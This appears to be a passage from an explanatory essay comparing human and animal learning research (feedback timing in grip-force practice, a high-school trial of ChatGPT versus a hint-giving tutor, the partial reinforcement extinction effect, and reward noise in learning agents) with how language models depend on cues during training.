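Feedback given while a person is still moving is more like a hint in a prompt. In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) asked people to squeeze a device with a changing amount of force. During 12 practice attempts, one group of 14 saw their force and the target together on a screen as they squeezed, and another saw the same display only after each attempt. A third group chose between these two timings before each attempt. Everyone took a test without feedback a week later.

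The group with live feedback made the smallest errors in practice but the largest in the test, where its average error score was 11.0. The group that saw the display afterward scored 6.7, and the group that chose scored 5.2. The live-feedback group's test score was not significantly better than its score before practice. It had apparently learned to follow the screen and little else, as the two-weight model predicts for an exact cue. But no group practiced without feedback, so the experiment can't show whether live feedback was worse than none.

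People who could choose when to see the live display used it less as practice went on, from 61% of attempts in the first third to 45% in the second and 29% in the last. This resembles the gradual withdrawal of skill files from language-model agents. To test whether the schedule explained the benefit, Akizuki and colleagues gave 17 people the schedules that 17 others had chosen. A week later, those who had chosen their own schedules scored 4.9, better than the 8.6 scored by those given the same schedules. The schedule alone therefore can't account for the advantage. People may ask for help when they need it, which a copied schedule can't reproduce.

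Delaying feedback seems to have a similar effect. Anderson, Magill and colleagues (2005) gave 56 people feedback on an aiming task either immediately after each attempt or two attempts later. The delayed-feedback group was less accurate at the start and end of practice, but its performance declined less when feedback stopped.

### Students with an AI tutor

The clearest human evidence comes from a classroom. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest worked without AI. All of them then took a test without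 AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to students who never had AI:

| Version | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | No different |

The students without AI are a cue-free baseline, which most of the motor-learning experiments lack. They took the same test, so missing information can't explain why the ordinary ChatGPT group did worse. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used ChatGPT as a "crutch" during practice. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

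The hint-giving tutor improved students' performance during practice much more than ordinary ChatGPT did, without the later harm. A large drop after help is removed is therefore a poor measure of damage, as it was for the agents trained on skill files. The kind of help seems to matter more, which fits Xia and colleagues' distinction between a hint that suggests a strategy and one that supplies the critical step. But the tutor did not improve test performance, even though its students had solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI.

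Because the students took the test without AI, it can't show whether they would have accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

### Why occasional rewards make behavior last

Researchers often cite animal experiments as evidence that an unreliable signal produces more durable learning. An animal that earns food every time it presses a lever usually stops pressing soon after the food ends, while one that earned food only some of the time usually keeps pressing for longer. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where "extinction" means the fading of a behavior after its reward stops. The effect occurs in many species, according to *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds.

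A typical experiment has a training phase with rewards and an extinction phase without them. Van Fleet (1963) compared lever pulling in extinction after reward rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The leading explanation for why behaviour persists longer after occasional rewards is that their end is harder to notice. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes occasional reward as making extinction harder to distinguish from training.

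A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a fraction r of responses earned a reward in training, each unrewarded response multiplies the odds that rewards have ended by 1/(1 − r). Suppose the learner starts 99% sure that rewards are continuing. The middle column of the table gives the number of unrewarded responses after which rewards are at least as likely to have ended as to be continuing.

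| Responses rewarded in training | Unrewarded responses until an end is likely | Unrewarded responses until four expected rewards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 |
| 25% | 16 | 16 |

The last column shows a related explanation, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes as counting the expected rewards that fail to arrive. With a threshold of four missing rewards, this explanation gives nearly the same predictions, except when every response earned a reward. The same reasoning applied to the people in the reversal-learning task, for whom switching made sense only after several failures.

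Two older theories rely less on inference, and in both an unrewarded response becomes a reason to continue. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarizes them, frustration theory proposes that animals on occasional rewards learn to keep responding while expecting disappointment, and sequential theory proposes that they learn that a run of failures often comes before a reward.

A simpler mechanism can operate when trials follow each other closely. An animal may still remember the last reward when it responds again, and that memory can become part of what triggers the response. During extinction the memory is missing, which is unfamiliar to an animal that was fed on every trial. An animal that was fed on only some trials has practiced responding both with and without the memory, much like a model trained with cue dropout. This can't be the whole explanation, because birds also show the effect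 when trials are far apart.

None of these explanations implies that occasional rewards improve judgment. The correct movement stays the same after feedback stops, so a person who continues to make it is succeeding, whereas an animal that keeps pressing a lever after it stops producing food is wasting effort. The animal trained on occasional rewards keeps pressing longer partly because it is slower to detect the change. Gamblers similarly keep playing slot machines through long runs of losses, although *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* notes that there is little direct evidence that partial reinforcement is the cause.

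### Why a frozen model shows no extinction

The comparison with language models works best for practice with a cue followed by a test without it, as in the grip-force and ChatGPT experiments. It fails for extinction, because an animal keeps learning from each unrewarded press, while a frozen model keeps producing the same behaviour whether training rewarded it every time or one time in four.

A frozen model could show the effect if, like the network that learned to switch levers after a run of failures, it received past rewards as input. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites an artificial agent of roughly this kind. The agent used the time since its last reward to detect whether its situation had changed and, like animals, persisted longer when it had been rewarded only occasionally.

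Learning and forgetting also complicate the tests of feedback. The rats still received food for half of their correct sequences after the lights and tones stopped, and their accuracy kept rising. Schmidt and Shapiro's students may have forgotten part of the task over two days. A frozen model does not change during a test, so a comparison of its performance with and without the cue is easier to interpret.

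### Noisy rewards and exploration

People can benefit from some noise in a reward while they are still learning. In the "Farming on Mars" experiments, Gureckis and colleagues added four levels of random noise to the rewards people earned in a decision task. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) reports that a small amount of noise improved performance and a large amount reduced it. The proposed reason is that inconsistent rewards kept people from settling on a simple but wrong strategy and led them to try alternatives.

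Vivanti and colleagues demonstrate a similar benefit in artificial agents choosing between two levers. The left lever always gave a reward of 0, while the right gave an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.5. After a run of low rewards from the right lever, an agent could rate it below the left one. Because the left lever kept giving 0, the agent then had no reason to switch back, and all 100 agents eventually got stuck on the left. When the researchers added noise to the left lever's reward, its estimated value sometimes fell far enough for an agent to try the right lever again, and most agents ended up choosing the right.

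This is consistent with the earlier result that random noise leaves the best policy unchanged, because the right lever was always better and noise only helped the agents find it. In both cases the benefit came from exploration while the learners were still receiving rewards, so neither is evidence that noise makes a learner less dependent on its reward.
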